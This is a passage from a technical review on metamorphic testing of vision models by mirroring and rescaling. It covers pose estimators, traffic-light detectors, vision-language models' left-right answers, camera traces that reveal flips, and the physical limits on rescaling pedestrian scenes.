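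Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The Devil is in the Details*, found a related mistake in most of the leading pose-estimation systems. These systems often process an image and its mirror image, mirror the second result back, and average the two to improve accuracy. Their networks also output a map smaller than the input. If the input was 192 pixels wide and the output 48, the systems converted between the two by dividing by 4. But measured from the centre of the first pixel to the centre of the last, the input is 191 units wide and the output 47, and 191/47 is slightly more than 4.

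Suppose a network makes no errors of its own and the true keypoint is at pixel 100 of the input.

1. In the original image, the network places the keypoint at 100/4 = 25 on the output map.
2. In the mirrored image, the keypoint is at 191 − 100 = 91, so the network places it at 91/4 = 22.75.
3. Mirroring this back on the output map gives 47 − 22.75 = 24.25.

The two results differ by 0.75 output pixels, or 3 input pixels. A mirror test uses the same steps, so it would show a gap of 3 input pixels even for a flawless network. For a network that shrinks its input by a factor of s, the gap is (s − 1)/s output pixels. Averaging the two results halves the error, to 0.375 output pixels for s = 4. Multiplying by 47/191 instead of dividing by 4 removes the error, because both calculations then give 24.61.

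Several well-known systems shifted the mirrored result by one output pixel before averaging, with no stated reason. Huang and colleagues show that this shift reduces the error in the averaged result from 0.375 to 0.125 pixels, and they blame such unreported fixes for results that other teams could not reproduce.

The corrected procedure raised the average precision, a score from 0 to 100, of one network, HRNet-W32, from 73.5 to 75.2 on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photos. It raised the score of a simpler network from 70.2 to 71.7. These gains don't isolate the effect of the misalignment, because the procedure also corrected a rounding error in how systems turn output maps into coordinates, and the original versions of both networks already included the one-pixel shift. The gains were usually smaller with larger inputs. For the simpler network on COCO's validation photos, the gain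 fell from 1.6 to 0.8 points when the input grew from 256 × 192 to 384 × 288 pixels. This fits the explanation, because a given fraction of an output pixel covers less of the photo when the input is larger.

### MeT-Pose: mirroring people in photos

Duran, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems*, present a framework called MeT-Pose that tests pose estimators without hand-labelled keypoints. Its relations fall into three groups:

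- Changes of shape or orientation, such as mirroring, rotating and stretching. The keypoints should move with the image.
- Changes of quality, such as lower resolution, different brightness and motion blur. The keypoints should stay where they are.
- Changes of colour, such as greyscale or differently coloured clothes. Again, the keypoints should stay where they are.

The team tested Google's MediaPipe Holistic, which locates 33 points on the body, 21 on each hand and 468 on the face. They confirmed that it returns the same output every time for the same image by applying a transformation that leaves the image unchanged. They used 55,775 frames of sign-language interpreters from German weather forecasts (the PHOENIX dataset) and 835 frames from films (FLIC). The interpreters wear black in front of a plain background, whereas the film scenes vary widely.

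For each image, MeT-Pose measures how far each keypoint lies from its expected position and takes the median. It gives body distances in shoulder-widths, and hand distances as multiples of the distance from the wrist to the first joint of the middle finger. It counts a violation when the median exceeds a threshold. If the system being tested finds a person or hand in only one of the two images, the error counts as infinite. The team had no particular application in mind, so they tried thresholds from 0.01 to infinity.

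The table gives the share of images with a violation when mirroring was the only relation, and the corresponding share for greyscale.

| Images and transformation | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 1 | Infinite error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film frames, body, mirrored | 21.9% | 15.5% | 12.1% | 4.0% |
| Film frames, body, greyscale | 45.9% | 38.5% | 35.1% | 24.9% |
| Interpreters, left hand, mirrored | 29.1% | 16.2% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
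| Interpreters, left hand, greyscale | 27.1% | 17.4% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| Interpreters, right hand, mirrored | 31.1% | 17.9% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Interpreters, right hand, greyscale | 31.3% | 20.2% | 14.0% | 13.5% |

Removing the colour from a film frame disturbed the system much more than mirroring it. Of the film frames that failed the mirror test at a threshold of 0.2, 70% also failed the greyscale test. Many mirror violations therefore probably come from images on which the system is generally unstable, and have little to do with left and right.

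For the interpreters' bodies, mirroring and greyscale together produced violations in 0.19% of frames at a threshold of 0.1. The written definition of the mirror relation requires the keypoints to be mirrored but does not mention swapping "left" and "right" in their names. If the team had not made that swap, the shoulders alone would have been a full shoulder-width off, and nearly every frame would have failed.

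The film frames come with hand-labelled keypoints, so Duran and colleagues could compare the two kinds of test. At a threshold of 0.2, the labels showed an error in 23.4% of frames. Mirroring flagged fewer than half of these (10.8% of all frames). The rest passed because the system made nearly mirrored mistakes in the two images. Mirroring flagged another 4.7% of frames in which the labels showed no error. In those frames, the system may have made a mistake in the mirrored image or on an unlabelled keypoint.

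Combining relations flags many more frames. With all 122 settings at the same threshold, 100% of the interpreter frames and 99.8% of the film frames had at least one violation. The team considers these rates artificially high because some settings are irrelevant to the images. Using 19 selected settings still flagged 99.4% of the film frames, but only 36.7% of the interpreter frames.

### TigAug: traffic lights that move and change colour

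Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, use two relations to test programs that find traffic lights and read their state. If m is the detector, i an image and τ a transformation, the relations are

m[τ(i)] = m[i] for changes of weather or camera, and
m[τ(i)] = τ(m[i]) for changes to the traffic lights themselves.

Invariance means that adding snow or blur should not change where the detector finds a traffic light or what colour it reports. Equivariance means that the output should change to match a change in the scene. If the tester moves a light to the right by the width of its box, the detected box should move by the same amount. If the tester turns a red light green, the detected state should change from "stop" to "go".

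None of TigAug's twelve transformations is mirroring, but its treatment of labels applies to mirroring too. Recolouring a red left-turn arrow changes the class from "stop left" to "go left". Rotating a light between upright and horizontal also rotates its arrow, so "go left" becomes "go straight". Lu and colleagues also arrange the lamps so that red stays at the top of an upright light and on the left of a horizontal one. Mirroring a horizontal light would break that convention by putting the red lamp on the right. A tester who mirrors a street photo would therefore have to swap the "go left" and "go right" labels and decide whether horizontal lights are still in scope.

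TigAug's scaling rule, as printed, can leave a label off its object. To imitate a greater distance, TigAug enlarges the canvas by 320 pixels in width and 180 in height, fills in the new area, and shrinks the picture to its old size. The printed rule shrinks each label's box but leaves its centre where it was. Suppose the picture is 1,280 pixels wide and the new area is split evenly between the two sides. A light centred at 200 pixels then moves to 288, and a small box still centred at 200 misses it. The software itself presumably moves the boxes correctly, because the detectors' scores fell less for scaling than for any other transformation.

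The team tested four detectors on two sets of street images, one of 36,265 and one of 10,300. They scored them by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and tolerates small shifts of a box. Across all transformations, mAP fell by an average of 39.8%, with falls ranging from 17.1% for scaling to 63.9% for rotated lights. The YOLOv5 detector dropped from 0.615 to 0.422 on the larger set.

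Because mAP compares detections with known boxes, TigAug starts from labelled images and transforms their labels. It therefore depends more on correct answers than MeT-Pose does. Graduate students judged an average of 27.9% of the images from each transformation to be unnatural, and the detectors' scores fell less when the team removed these images. Retraining on altered images raised mAP on the altered test images by 67.5%, with the largest gain for rotated lights. The original detectors may have seen too few lights in the less common orientation.

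### Multimodal models and mirrored questions

Multimodal models, also called vision-language models, answer questions about images in words. A tester who mirrors the image may have to change the answer, the question or both. If the question asks whether a cup is left or right of a plate, the tester can keep the question and swap the expected answer. For a yes-or-no question ("Is the cup left of the plate?"), the tester can instead replace "left" with "right" and keep the answer. *SVQA-R1* (2025), a method for training such models, includes left–right answers that should reverse and bounding boxes that should move when the image flips.

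Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, show what can go wrong without this step. They tested 11 models on 133 alterations of images, including horizontal and vertical flips, but kept the questions and expected answers fixed. That works for a question about the number of cups, but on a question about left and right it penalises a model that correctly describes the mirrored image. On a general set of picture questions, vertical flips lowered accuracy more than 39 of 42 other alterations did at their highest severity. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong bias towards upright scenes. Some of the drop may instead come from upside-down text and from questions about above and below, whose expected answers were no longer right.

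*Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) describes a training method that uses a transformed image only if the new answer is defined and the question still makes sense. For example, it rejects inverting the colours of a photo when the question mentions a "big black bear". It accepts a mirrored image for a question about how fast a person is moving, because the answer stays the same. One model's estimate of the speed rose from 0.43 to 5.7 metres per second after a horizontal flip, and to 24.7 after a half-turn, about twice the speed of the fastest sprinters.

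#### Left or right?

In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five fairly small open models 383 questions about whether one object is left or right of another, first with the original image and then with its mirror image. Each question has two possible answers, and mirroring the image swaps the correct one. A model that gives the same answer twice is therefore wrong exactly once, while a model that changes its answer is either right both times or wrong both times. The last two columns follow from the counts they report.

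| Model | Correct on the original | Same answer twice (violation) | Right both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.1% | 46.0% | 48.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.1% | 8.6% | 85.4% | 6.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 72.1% | 19.8% | 63.7% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.2% | 6.3% | 89.8% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.2% | 8.6% | 87.5% | 3.9% |

The first and third models are about equally accurate on the original images, but the first breaks the relation more than twice as often. It answers "left" to 71.0% of the original questions, although "left" is correct for only 47.8%. Mirroring exposes this bias because "left" cannot be right for both an image and its mirror image. InternVL3-2B more often confuses the two sides in both images, and those answers pass the mirror test.

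"Left" was also always the first option in these questions, so a preference for the first option would look the same as a preference for "left". To separate the two, Cui and colleagues repeated their main analyses with the options reversed. This problem occurs in one example from *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning*, where a model picks option B both before and after the options swap places.

These models cut an image into small patches and attach a position code to each one, so mirroring the image both reverses the pattern inside every patch and moves the patch to the other side. To separate these effects, Cui and colleagues left the pixels unchanged and mirrored only the horizontal position codes inside the part of the model that processes the image. The models then gave the same answer as for the truly mirrored image on 84.3% to 93.2% of questions, so position codes strongly influence these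 answers. But each question had only two possible answers, so any disturbance that changed an answer produced the "mirrored" one, and the figure overstates how precisely the models follow the codes. Shifting the codes by half the image's width instead changed 77.6% to 84.0% of the answers that had been right for both images.

#### Text left over from the first image

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text then becomes part of the input. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) examined the effect of this reasoning using 151 left–right photos with no legible text. The score is how often a model gives the original photo's correct answer when it sees that photo, minus how often it gives the same answer when it sees the mirror image. A score of 100 points means the answer always follows the image, and 0 means the image makes no difference.

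Seven open models averaged 69.6 points when they answered directly. Zhang then had each model reason in writing about the original photo, removed the concluding sentence, and showed the model the mirrored photo with the old reasoning. The average fell to 3.4 points because the models were answering almost entirely from the text. This may not be a fault. Zhang accepts that a coherent reasoner should follow its own reasoning, and the tester deliberately made the text contradict the picture.

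In a similar experiment with drawings of overlapping shapes, three larger models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, did follow the new image when it contradicted their earlier text. Three other commercial models, which Zhang ran with reasoning mode switched off, kept following the text. For an ordinary mirror test, the tester should start a new conversation for the follow-up case, or swap every "left" and "right" in the text that describes the image.

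## How mirrored images differ from real ones

A correctly mirrored photo can be an image that no camera would have taken. Shop signs read backwards, most watches are on right wrists, and faint patterns left by the camera's software are reversed. The expected answer may still be right, since a mirrored photo of a dog shows a dog. But if the model will never be given such images in use, the test may be out of scope.

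### The case for reflection invariance

In *Reflection Invariance*, a position paper, Henderson and Izquierdo (2018) write that people recognise objects and scenes equally well in a photo and in its mirror image, and that computer vision should too. They want researchers to count consistency under reflection as a measure of quality. They make an exception for the smallest details, where the direction of an edge is useful information. In their view, orientation matters less as the region being described grows, until it is irrelevant for the image as a whole.

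Their evidence came from systems of the mid-2010s, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

- A scene recogniser gave four photos the same category after mirroring, but its confidence shifted. One photo's score for "skyscraper" fell from 0.72 to 0.66.
- Wolfram's image identifier labelled four photos at two sizes each. Mirroring changed three of the eight labels. The London skyline, for example, went from "oil refinery" to "industrial park".
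- Microsoft's How-Old.net guessed a lower age for both Alan Turing and Prince Charles when their portraits were mirrored. It also drew slightly smaller boxes around the mirrored faces, so the fault may lie in the face detector.

A handful of photos can show that inconsistencies exist but not how common they are. Consistent answers could also be wrong. Wolfram's program called one version of the Palace of Westminster photo a "fire truck" in both orientations.

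Rounding errors caused some of the inconsistency. Henderson and Izquierdo blurred images and their mirror images with OpenCV, a popular software library. With 32-bit numbers, the two results often failed to match, but with 64-bit numbers they were exact mirror images for every photo they tried. Rounding errors depend on the order in which a program adds numbers, and mirroring reverses that order. A test that requires exact equality can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the scene.

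*Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* (Corballis, 2018) explains that treating mirror images as equivalent is useful in nature, where the same object can appear from either side, but hinders reading, where *b* and *d* are different letters. *Mirror blindness* (Becker, Retell and Wolfe, 2023) reports eye-tracking experiments in which people were markedly bad at identifying a mirror-reversed shape when they searched for one. People may therefore tolerate mirroring partly because they fail to notice it, so the fact that a mirrored photo looks normal to a tester is weak evidence that it is normal for a network.

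### Telling a flipped photo from an original

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Chirality*, measured how much mirrored photos differ from real ones. In geometry, an object is chiral if no amount of turning and moving will make it match its mirror image. A left hand is chiral, and a plain cup is not. Lin and colleagues extend the idea from objects to collections of images. Let D(x) be the probability of image x in a collection, and let T be the horizontal flip. The collection is symmetric if

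D(x) = D(Tx)

for every image x, so that each photo is exactly as likely as its mirror image. Visual chirality is the extent to which this equation fails.

An object can be chiral even if a collection of its images is not, and vice versa. A hand is chiral, but a collection of hand photos may be symmetric because left and right hands are about equally common. A collection that only shows cars facing left is chiral, even though a car with matching sides is not.

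Nobody can work out the probability of every possible photo, so Lin and colleagues trained a network to tell originals from flipped copies. Given equal numbers of each, the probability that an image x is an original is D(x) / (D(x) + D(Tx)), where D(x) is the probability of x in the original collection and Tx is its mirror image. If the collection is symmetric, this is always one half, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Suppose every photo shows a wristwatch, 80% of the watches are on the left wrist, and there are no other clues. A classifier that answers "original" for a left wrist and "flipped" for a right wrist is correct 80% of the time.

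The main collection was 700,000 Instagram photos of people, and the team set aside 5,000 of them for testing. They began with a network that already recognised objects, hoping it would rely on objects more than on faint pixel patterns. In the first version, they shrank each photo to 512 × 512 pixels. In the second, they cut a window of that size from a random place in the photo. In the third, they also used a text detector to remove photos containing writing. They then tested the trained networks on photos from Flickr.

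| Training photos | Preparation | Accuracy on Instagram | Accuracy on Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Shrunk | 92% | 57% |
| All | Random windows | 80% | 59% |
| Without text | Random windows | 74% | 55% |

The first network did best on Instagram but lost 35 percentage points on Flickr, while the second lost 21. Lin and colleagues found that the first network relied heavily on the corners and edges of photos, where file compression leaves asymmetric marks that presumably differ between the two sites. The Flickr photos also include landscapes and close-ups, which have fewer clues than photos of people. None of the networks trained on Flickr photos, so the last column probably understates how well a network could learn to spot flips there.

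#### Collars, watches and guitars

To find the clues, the team mapped which parts of each photo contributed most to the network's answer, then grouped similar parts together. Text was the strongest clue. Others included shirt collars, watches, and phones held up to take a picture in a mirror. Collar buttons are usually on a consistent side, and people typically wear watches on the left wrist. Guitars are nearly symmetric, but most players have their left hand on the fretboard.

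Faces also contain clues. A network trained on portraits from a collection of 70,000 detected flips with 81% accuracy, and with 60% accuracy on a separate collection. The team checked some portraits by hand and found that, where a parting was visible, hair was parted from left to right about twice as often as from right to left. More than two thirds of the people looked more towards the left. The researchers suggest that right-handed combing and a dominant eye could explain these patterns, but they did not test either idea. They guess that a group of clues around beards arises because men tend to shave or groom with the right hand.

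They used the second face collection because the face detector that helped to assemble the first might have favoured faces turned one way. Tombs and Lester (2021), in *A method to challenge symmetries in data with self-supervised learning*, treat this as a general problem. In their method, an algorithm has to tell a real item from its transformed copy. If it succeeds, the data are asymmetric, although the asymmetry may come from how they were collected or processed. If it fails, the data may still be asymmetric, because a better algorithm might succeed.

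Most of these clues can show that a photo is unusual, but not that it was mirrored. Some guitarists are left-handed, some people wear a watch on the right wrist, and a selfie taken in a mirror contains backward writing. In *Mirror Detection with the Visual Chirality Cue* (2022), Tan, Lin and colleagues trained a flip classifier on photos that contain mirrors, and it reached only 58.5%. They attribute this to the mix of mirrored and unmirrored content in every photo. Their detector instead looks for the difference region by region.

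### Traces of the camera

Even a perfectly symmetric world could produce photos whose flips are detectable. Lin and colleagues explain this by comparing the order of two operations. Let J be a processing step, such as compression, and let x now stand for the image before that step. When a tester flips a finished photo, the result is T(J(x)). A camera pointed at a mirrored world would instead produce J(T(x)). The difference between them is

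E(x) = J(T(x)) − T(J(x)).

If E(x) is zero for every image, the step commutes with the flip and leaves no sign that anyone flipped the photo. Lin and colleagues prove that such a step keeps a symmetric collection symmetric. The converse is not always true, because several steps that don't commute with the flip can cancel out across a collection.

#### JPEG blocks

JPEG, the usual format for photos, divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, starting from the top left, and compresses each block separately. In an image 100 pixels wide, the block boundaries lie at 8, 16 and so on up to 96, which leaves a strip 4 pixels wide at the right edge. Flipping the image after compression moves this strip to the left edge and the boundaries to 4, 12 and so on up to 92. A photo of the mirrored scene would have boundaries at 8, 16 and so on up to 96, so their position can distinguish a flipped image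 from a real one.

In a JPEG image 104 pixels wide, the brightness blocks line up again after a flip because 104 is a multiple of 8. But JPEG typically stores colour at half the resolution, so each colour block is 16 pixels wide in the original image. A flip moves the colour boundaries at 16, 32, …, 96 to 88, 72, …, 8, which no longer match the original ones. Both sets of blocks line up only when the width is divisible by 16.

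Partial blocks can also misalign a test image and its labels. The program jpegtran flips JPEG files by rearranging their blocks without decompressing them. By default, according to Arch Linux's manual page *JPEGTRAN(1)*, it leaves a partial column of blocks at the right edge where it is. In the image 100 pixels wide, it would reverse the first 96 columns and leave the last 4 alone. Pixel x in the reversed columns would move to 95 − x instead of 99 − x, so every mirrored label there would miss its object by 4 pixels.

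#### Colour mosaics

Many digital cameras measure only one colour at each pixel, through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. Software then estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. In a common layout, the top row runs green, red, green, red, and the next row runs blue, green, blue, green.

If the image is 4 pixels wide, its top row is green, red, green, red. Reversing that row gives red, green, red, green, which this camera never produces. If the image is 5 pixels wide, the row is green, red, green, red, green, which is the same in both directions. Flipping the image before or after this step therefore gives the same result only when the width is odd. The other step requires a width divisible by 16, and no odd number is, so flipping a photo that has gone through both steps always leaves a trace.

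Lin and colleagues checked these predictions on random noise, which has no inherent left or right. They trained a separate network for each combination of processing and image size. Each network either detected flips almost perfectly or did no better than chance, as predicted.

| Processing | 99 pixels wide | 100 pixels wide | 112 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour mosaic | chance | detected | detected |
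| JPEG | detected | detected | chance |
| Both | detected | detected | detected |

Cutting a random window from the image hid the trace when only one of the steps was applied, because after cropping, a flipped grid looks like an ordinary grid that starts somewhere else. With both steps, the network still scored 100% because the two grids have a fixed relationship. In the layout above, every JPEG block starts on an even-numbered column, counting from zero, so the top row has a red filter just left of each block boundary and a green one just right of it. A flip swaps these colors, and no choice of window can swap them back.

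Noise images show that removing text and people would not be enough to make a flip undetectable. The trace may be stronger or weaker in an ordinary photo, because real cameras apply many other steps.

#### Flipping a raw image correctly

Some networks work on raw images, the sensor readings before software fills in the missing colours. In *Learning Raw Image Denoising with Bayer Pattern Unification and Bayer Preserving Augmentation*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) show how to flip these images without changing the sensor's colour pattern. If the top row runs blue, green, blue, green, a flip turns it into green, blue, green, blue. Cutting off the first and last columns makes it start with blue again.

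Programs often pack each 2 × 2 square of the mosaic into one cell with four values. Flipping the grid of cells is a common shortcut, but it reverses the order of the squares without reversing the columns inside them, so columns 1, 2, 3, 4 become 3, 4, 1, 2 instead of 4, 3, 2, 1. Liu and colleagues trained networks to remove noise from raw images and measured quality in decibels, where higher is better. Compared with training on no flipped images, adding correctly flipped ones improved quality slightly, by 0.04 to 0.10 decibels depending on the mosaic layout, and adding incorrectly flipped ones lowered it by a similarly small 0.04 to 0.12 decibels.

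### What a detectable flip means for a test

The expected answer for a mirrored image can still be right even if the flip is detectable. The equation D(x) = D(Tx) concerns how common images are, whereas a mirror test depends on what the right answers are. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately, mainly for rotations. Its first score is the accuracy of a classifier that separates original examples from randomly transformed ones. The second measures how much an example's orientation helps to predict its label.

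In a collection of 133,000 small molecules, the classifier reached 98.3%, probably because the software that generated the molecules had aligned them. Orientation was almost useless for predicting properties such as heat capacity, which don't change when a molecule is turned. Training on rotated molecules did little or no harm to predictions of nearly all properties and often improved them. For 3D models of everyday objects, however, orientation gave some indication of what the object was, and training on rotated copies lowered accuracy on the normal test set from 78% to 62%. Rotating a chair doesn't change what it is, but a network trained on chairs in every position can no longer use the fact that most chairs are upright.

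Flipping an image sometimes makes its label wrong. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a program that uses an editing instruction to find the edited part of an image. Its training procedure flipped half the images but left the instructions unchanged. About 5.7% of the instructions contained expressions such as "on the left", so roughly 2.9% of the training examples could name the wrong side. If a test reported a violation on such an example, the tester would be at fault, even if the image looked familiar.

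If the label is right and the model still fails, the model may have misunderstood the scene, or the flipped image may have been unfamiliar in a way that will never matter in use. Backward text is an example of the second case, called extrinsic equivariance, unless the model will also see mirrors in use. Traces left by the camera are harder to judge because the tester can't see them.

#### Can invisible traces change an answer?

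*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) studied 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Simple classifiers could often use these numbers to tell which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had, in some cases with over 80% accuracy. For one version of the encoder CLIP, 70% of a photo's ten closest matches came from the same type of camera, smartphone or otherwise. Object recognition also became less accurate when images of the wrong class had been processed the same way as the test image and images of the right class had not.

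A follow-up traces this sensitivity to the training data. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed a standard image collection so that each class of object tended to have its own JPEG setting. The stronger they made this link, the more the trained network's object recognition depended on compression. Sensitivity to other traces, such as resizing, also rose. Ordinary collections contain weaker links of this kind. For instance, photos with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. Training with altered colours, blur and greyscale together greatly reduced the sensitivity.

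Neither study tested flips, so they make it plausible that a flip's invisible traces could change a model's answer, but they don't show it. Any effect may also be smaller because, as Lin and colleagues note, many image classifiers train on randomly flipped photos, which expose them to the traces in both orientations.

Impossible images can also be harmless. *MOO* (2026) covers networks that recognise individual cows by their markings. Flipping a photo of a cow's left flank produces what looks like a right flank, but with markings that the real right flank does not have. Without flips in training, a network trained only on left views scored 0.99 out of 1 on left views and 0.96 on right views. With flips, it scored 0.99 on both.

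#### Narrowing down the cause

A tester can separate some of these explanations with a control. Cropping 4 pixels from the left edge of a photo shifts the compression grid without reversing left and right. If the model's answer changes as much after the crop as after the flip, the reversal is probably not the cause. The tester could also train a classifier to detect flipped photos and check whether violations are concentrated in the photos whose flips it detects most easily. If they are, that would suggest the cause is unfamiliar input, although a photo full of text might be difficult for other reasons.

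Mirror tests should compare a network's answers rather than its internal numbers, because some of the internal change after a flip is useful information about left and right. In *Unsupervised Pixel-Level Semantic Left-Right Understanding of In-the-Wild Images*, Wang, Weißberg and Bernard (2026) used the differences between an encoder's output for a photo and for its mirror image to label which pixels belong to an object's own left side and which to its right. They trained on ordinary photos and 3D shapes, mostly of people and four-legged animals, and the method also worked on types of object absent from the 3D shapes, such as cars and trains. They avoided vertical flips because upside-down objects are rare in encoders' training data, which makes the results less reliable.

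A simpler precaution is to use only pictures that contain no visible clues to mirroring. *Pseudoneglect during object search in naturalistic scenes*, a psychology experiment on how people search the two sides of a picture, used 148 photos chosen so that nothing in them would reveal that some were mirrored. A tester who does the same for a driving model has to leave out street scenes with signs and shop fronts, which are often the scenes the model most needs to handle.

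## What rescaling keeps and what it changes

A rescaled photo lacks the most obvious signs of mirroring, because its lettering is still readable and watches stay on the usual wrist. Rescaling causes problems for anything whose size stays fixed. Resolution rescaling changes how many pixels describe a scene, while the filters inside a network still cover the same number of pixels. Metric rescaling makes the scene itself larger or smaller, so it no longer matches the real size of a person's legs or the length of a car.

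### The same street in fewer pixels

Spieker and colleagues changed YNet's default scale factor of 0.25 to 0.2 and 0.3, so a map 1,000 pixels wide became 200 or 300 pixels wide instead of 250. People's expected paths in metres stay the same. To compare two predictions, the tester divides the coordinates of each by the scale factor used to produce it, converting both back to original pixels.

The table assumes that one original pixel covers 3 centimetres of ground and that a walker moves at 1.29 metres per second, with 0.4 seconds between positions.

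| | Factor 0.2 | Factor 0.25 (default) | Factor 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map width | 200 pixels | 250 pixels | 300 pixels |
| Ground under one map pixel | 15 cm | 12 cm | 10 cm |
| Ground under a filter 3 pixels wide | 45 cm | 36 cm | 30 cm |
| Distance between the walker's positions | 3.4 pixels | 4.3 pixels | 5.2 pixels |

Convolutional networks, a common choice for maps and images, slide small filters over their input, and each filter has a fixed width in pixels. At a factor of 0.2, a filter covers a strip of ground 25% wider than it did in training (56% more area), and at 0.3 the strip is 17% narrower (31% less area). A filter that learned to respond to a footpath of a certain width will respond best to a wider one at 0.2 and a narrower one at 0.3.

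The walker's apparent speed changes too. At 0.3, the network receives the same numbers that the default setting would produce for a street 20% larger, with people walking at 1.55 metres per second. Unless the network also receives the factor, it has to infer the scale from clues such as the width of a road. A network that relies on how many pixels people usually cover can produce a violation, even though that pattern holds in its training data.

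Whether that matters depends on how people will use the model. If every map comes from one fixed camera and the software always shrinks it by 0.25, other factors are out of scope. But a drone that climbs from 50 to 60 metres makes each pixel cover 20% more ground. Spieker and colleagues chose factors near the default to keep the input from differing too much from the training data, but rescaling produced more violations than mirroring.

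Some of the disturbance may come from padding. Many networks halve the map several times, and five halvings require a width divisible by 32. To reach such a width, a program would add 6 blank columns to the 250-pixel map, 24 to the 200-pixel map and 20 to the 300-pixel map. A tester can check for this by padding the default map to 288 pixels and running the model again. If the prediction changes, the scale is not the only cause of the disturbance.

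#### Missing fences and false stripes

A simple program shrinks a map of surface classes by keeping every fourth pixel at a scale of 0.25, or every fifth at 0.2, and skipping the rest. It can't average the class numbers, because if grass is 1, pavement 2 and road 3, the average of grass and road would be pavement.

A fence 3 original pixels wide has a 75% chance of appearing on the map at a scale of 0.25, depending on its position, but only a 60% chance at 0.2. If it disappears, the follow-up case shows open ground where the source case had a barrier, and a path straight through is a reasonable prediction. An object at least as wide as the spacing between kept pixels always appears at least in part.

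Skipping pixels can also create patterns that weren't in the original image, which is called aliasing. Suppose a photo shows a crossing with white and black stripes, each 3 pixels wide. Keeping every fifth pixel gives white, black, black, black, white, white, and then repeats. The crossing now seems to have stripes 15 original pixels wide. Blurring the photo before skipping pixels prevents this by turning the stripes an even grey. For a class map, a program can make a separate layer for each class and record what share of each new pixel is grass, pavement or road.

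Unlike mirroring, rescaling is reversible only if the tester keeps the original picture, because nobody can rebuild the 250-pixel map from the 200-pixel one alone.

### A square twice as wide

Metric rescaling also changes how fast people appear to move. Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, used cameras to track 40 people walking in a hospital corridor. The preferred speed of people walking alone averaged 1.29 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

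If a tester doubles every distance and leaves the time steps alone, the average speed becomes 2.58 metres per second, which is (2.58 − 1.29)/0.19 = 6.8 standard deviations above the measured average. A sample of 40 is too small to show much about how rare such speeds are, but according to *Gait Transitions in Human Infants*, adults switch from walking to running at about 1.88 to 2.35 metres per second, so the average pedestrian in the doubled square would be running.

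#### The Froude number

Leg length and gravity limit how fast a person can walk. With each step, the body swings over the foot on the ground in an arc whose radius is roughly the leg length L. To stay on this arc at speed v, a body of mass m needs a downward pull of mv²/L, and gravity supplies at most mg. The ratio of the two is the Froude number:

Fr = v²/(gL).

Above a Froude number of 1, gravity cannot hold the body on the arc, and the walker would leave the ground. *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity* puts this limit at about 10 kilometres per hour for an average person. Adults normally start running well before that, at a Froude number close to 0.5, according to *Vaulting mechanics successfully predict decrease in walk–run transition speed with incline*. Someone with legs 0.9 metres long reaches 0.5 at 2.1 metres per second. Doubling that person's speed from 1.29 to 2.58 metres per second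 quadruples the Froude number, from 0.19 to 0.75.

William Froude originally used the Froude number to compare ships of very different sizes. Under the principle of dynamic similarity, bodies of the same shape move in similar ways when their Froude numbers are equal. *Human Locomotion under Reduced Gravity Conditions* states that the bodies must be geometrically similar and that lengths, times and forces must all scale consistently. One researcher used the principle to estimate the strides of the tiny and giant peoples in *Gulliver's Travels*.

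A giant with legs 1.8 metres long would therefore walk at 1.29 × √2 = 1.82 metres per second, and each stride would take 1.41 times as long as ours. These figures are only estimates. *Dynamic similarity and the peculiar allometry of maximum running speed* points out that top running speed does not keep rising with body size across animals, although the Froude number predicts that it would. A doubled square full of giants might be close to a scaled copy of the original, but a real square of that size is not, because the people in it have legs of ordinary length.

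#### Why slowing the clock doesn't help

A tester could slow the doubled scene's clock so that positions are 0.8 seconds apart instead of 0.4. This returns the walkers to 1.29 metres per second but makes other human quantities wrong.

Moussaïd and colleagues describe how a lone walker speeds up with the equation

dv/dt = (v₀ − v)/τ,

where v₀ is the preferred speed and τ is a relaxation time, which they measured as 0.54 seconds. A person starting from rest reaches 63% of the preferred speed after that time. Their model also includes a tendency to keep away from walls, with a range of about 30 centimetres based on earlier work. The table shows what happens to these quantities when every distance doubles.

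| | Real walker | Same clock | Clock slowed by √2 | Clock slowed by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 1.29 | 2.58 | 1.82 | 1.29 |
| Froude number, 0.9 m legs | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Relaxation time (s) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.08 |
| Acceleration from rest (m/s²) | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Range of a wall's influence (m) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Slowing the clock by a factor of 2 restores the original speed but leaves the acceleration at half its original value. If the clock is slowed by √2 instead, the acceleration is right but people walk too fast. Neither change restores the 30 centimetres, because changing the time between positions doesn't change lengths. For the same reason, slowing the clock can't restore the distance people keep when they pass each other, which depends on the width of their shoulders.

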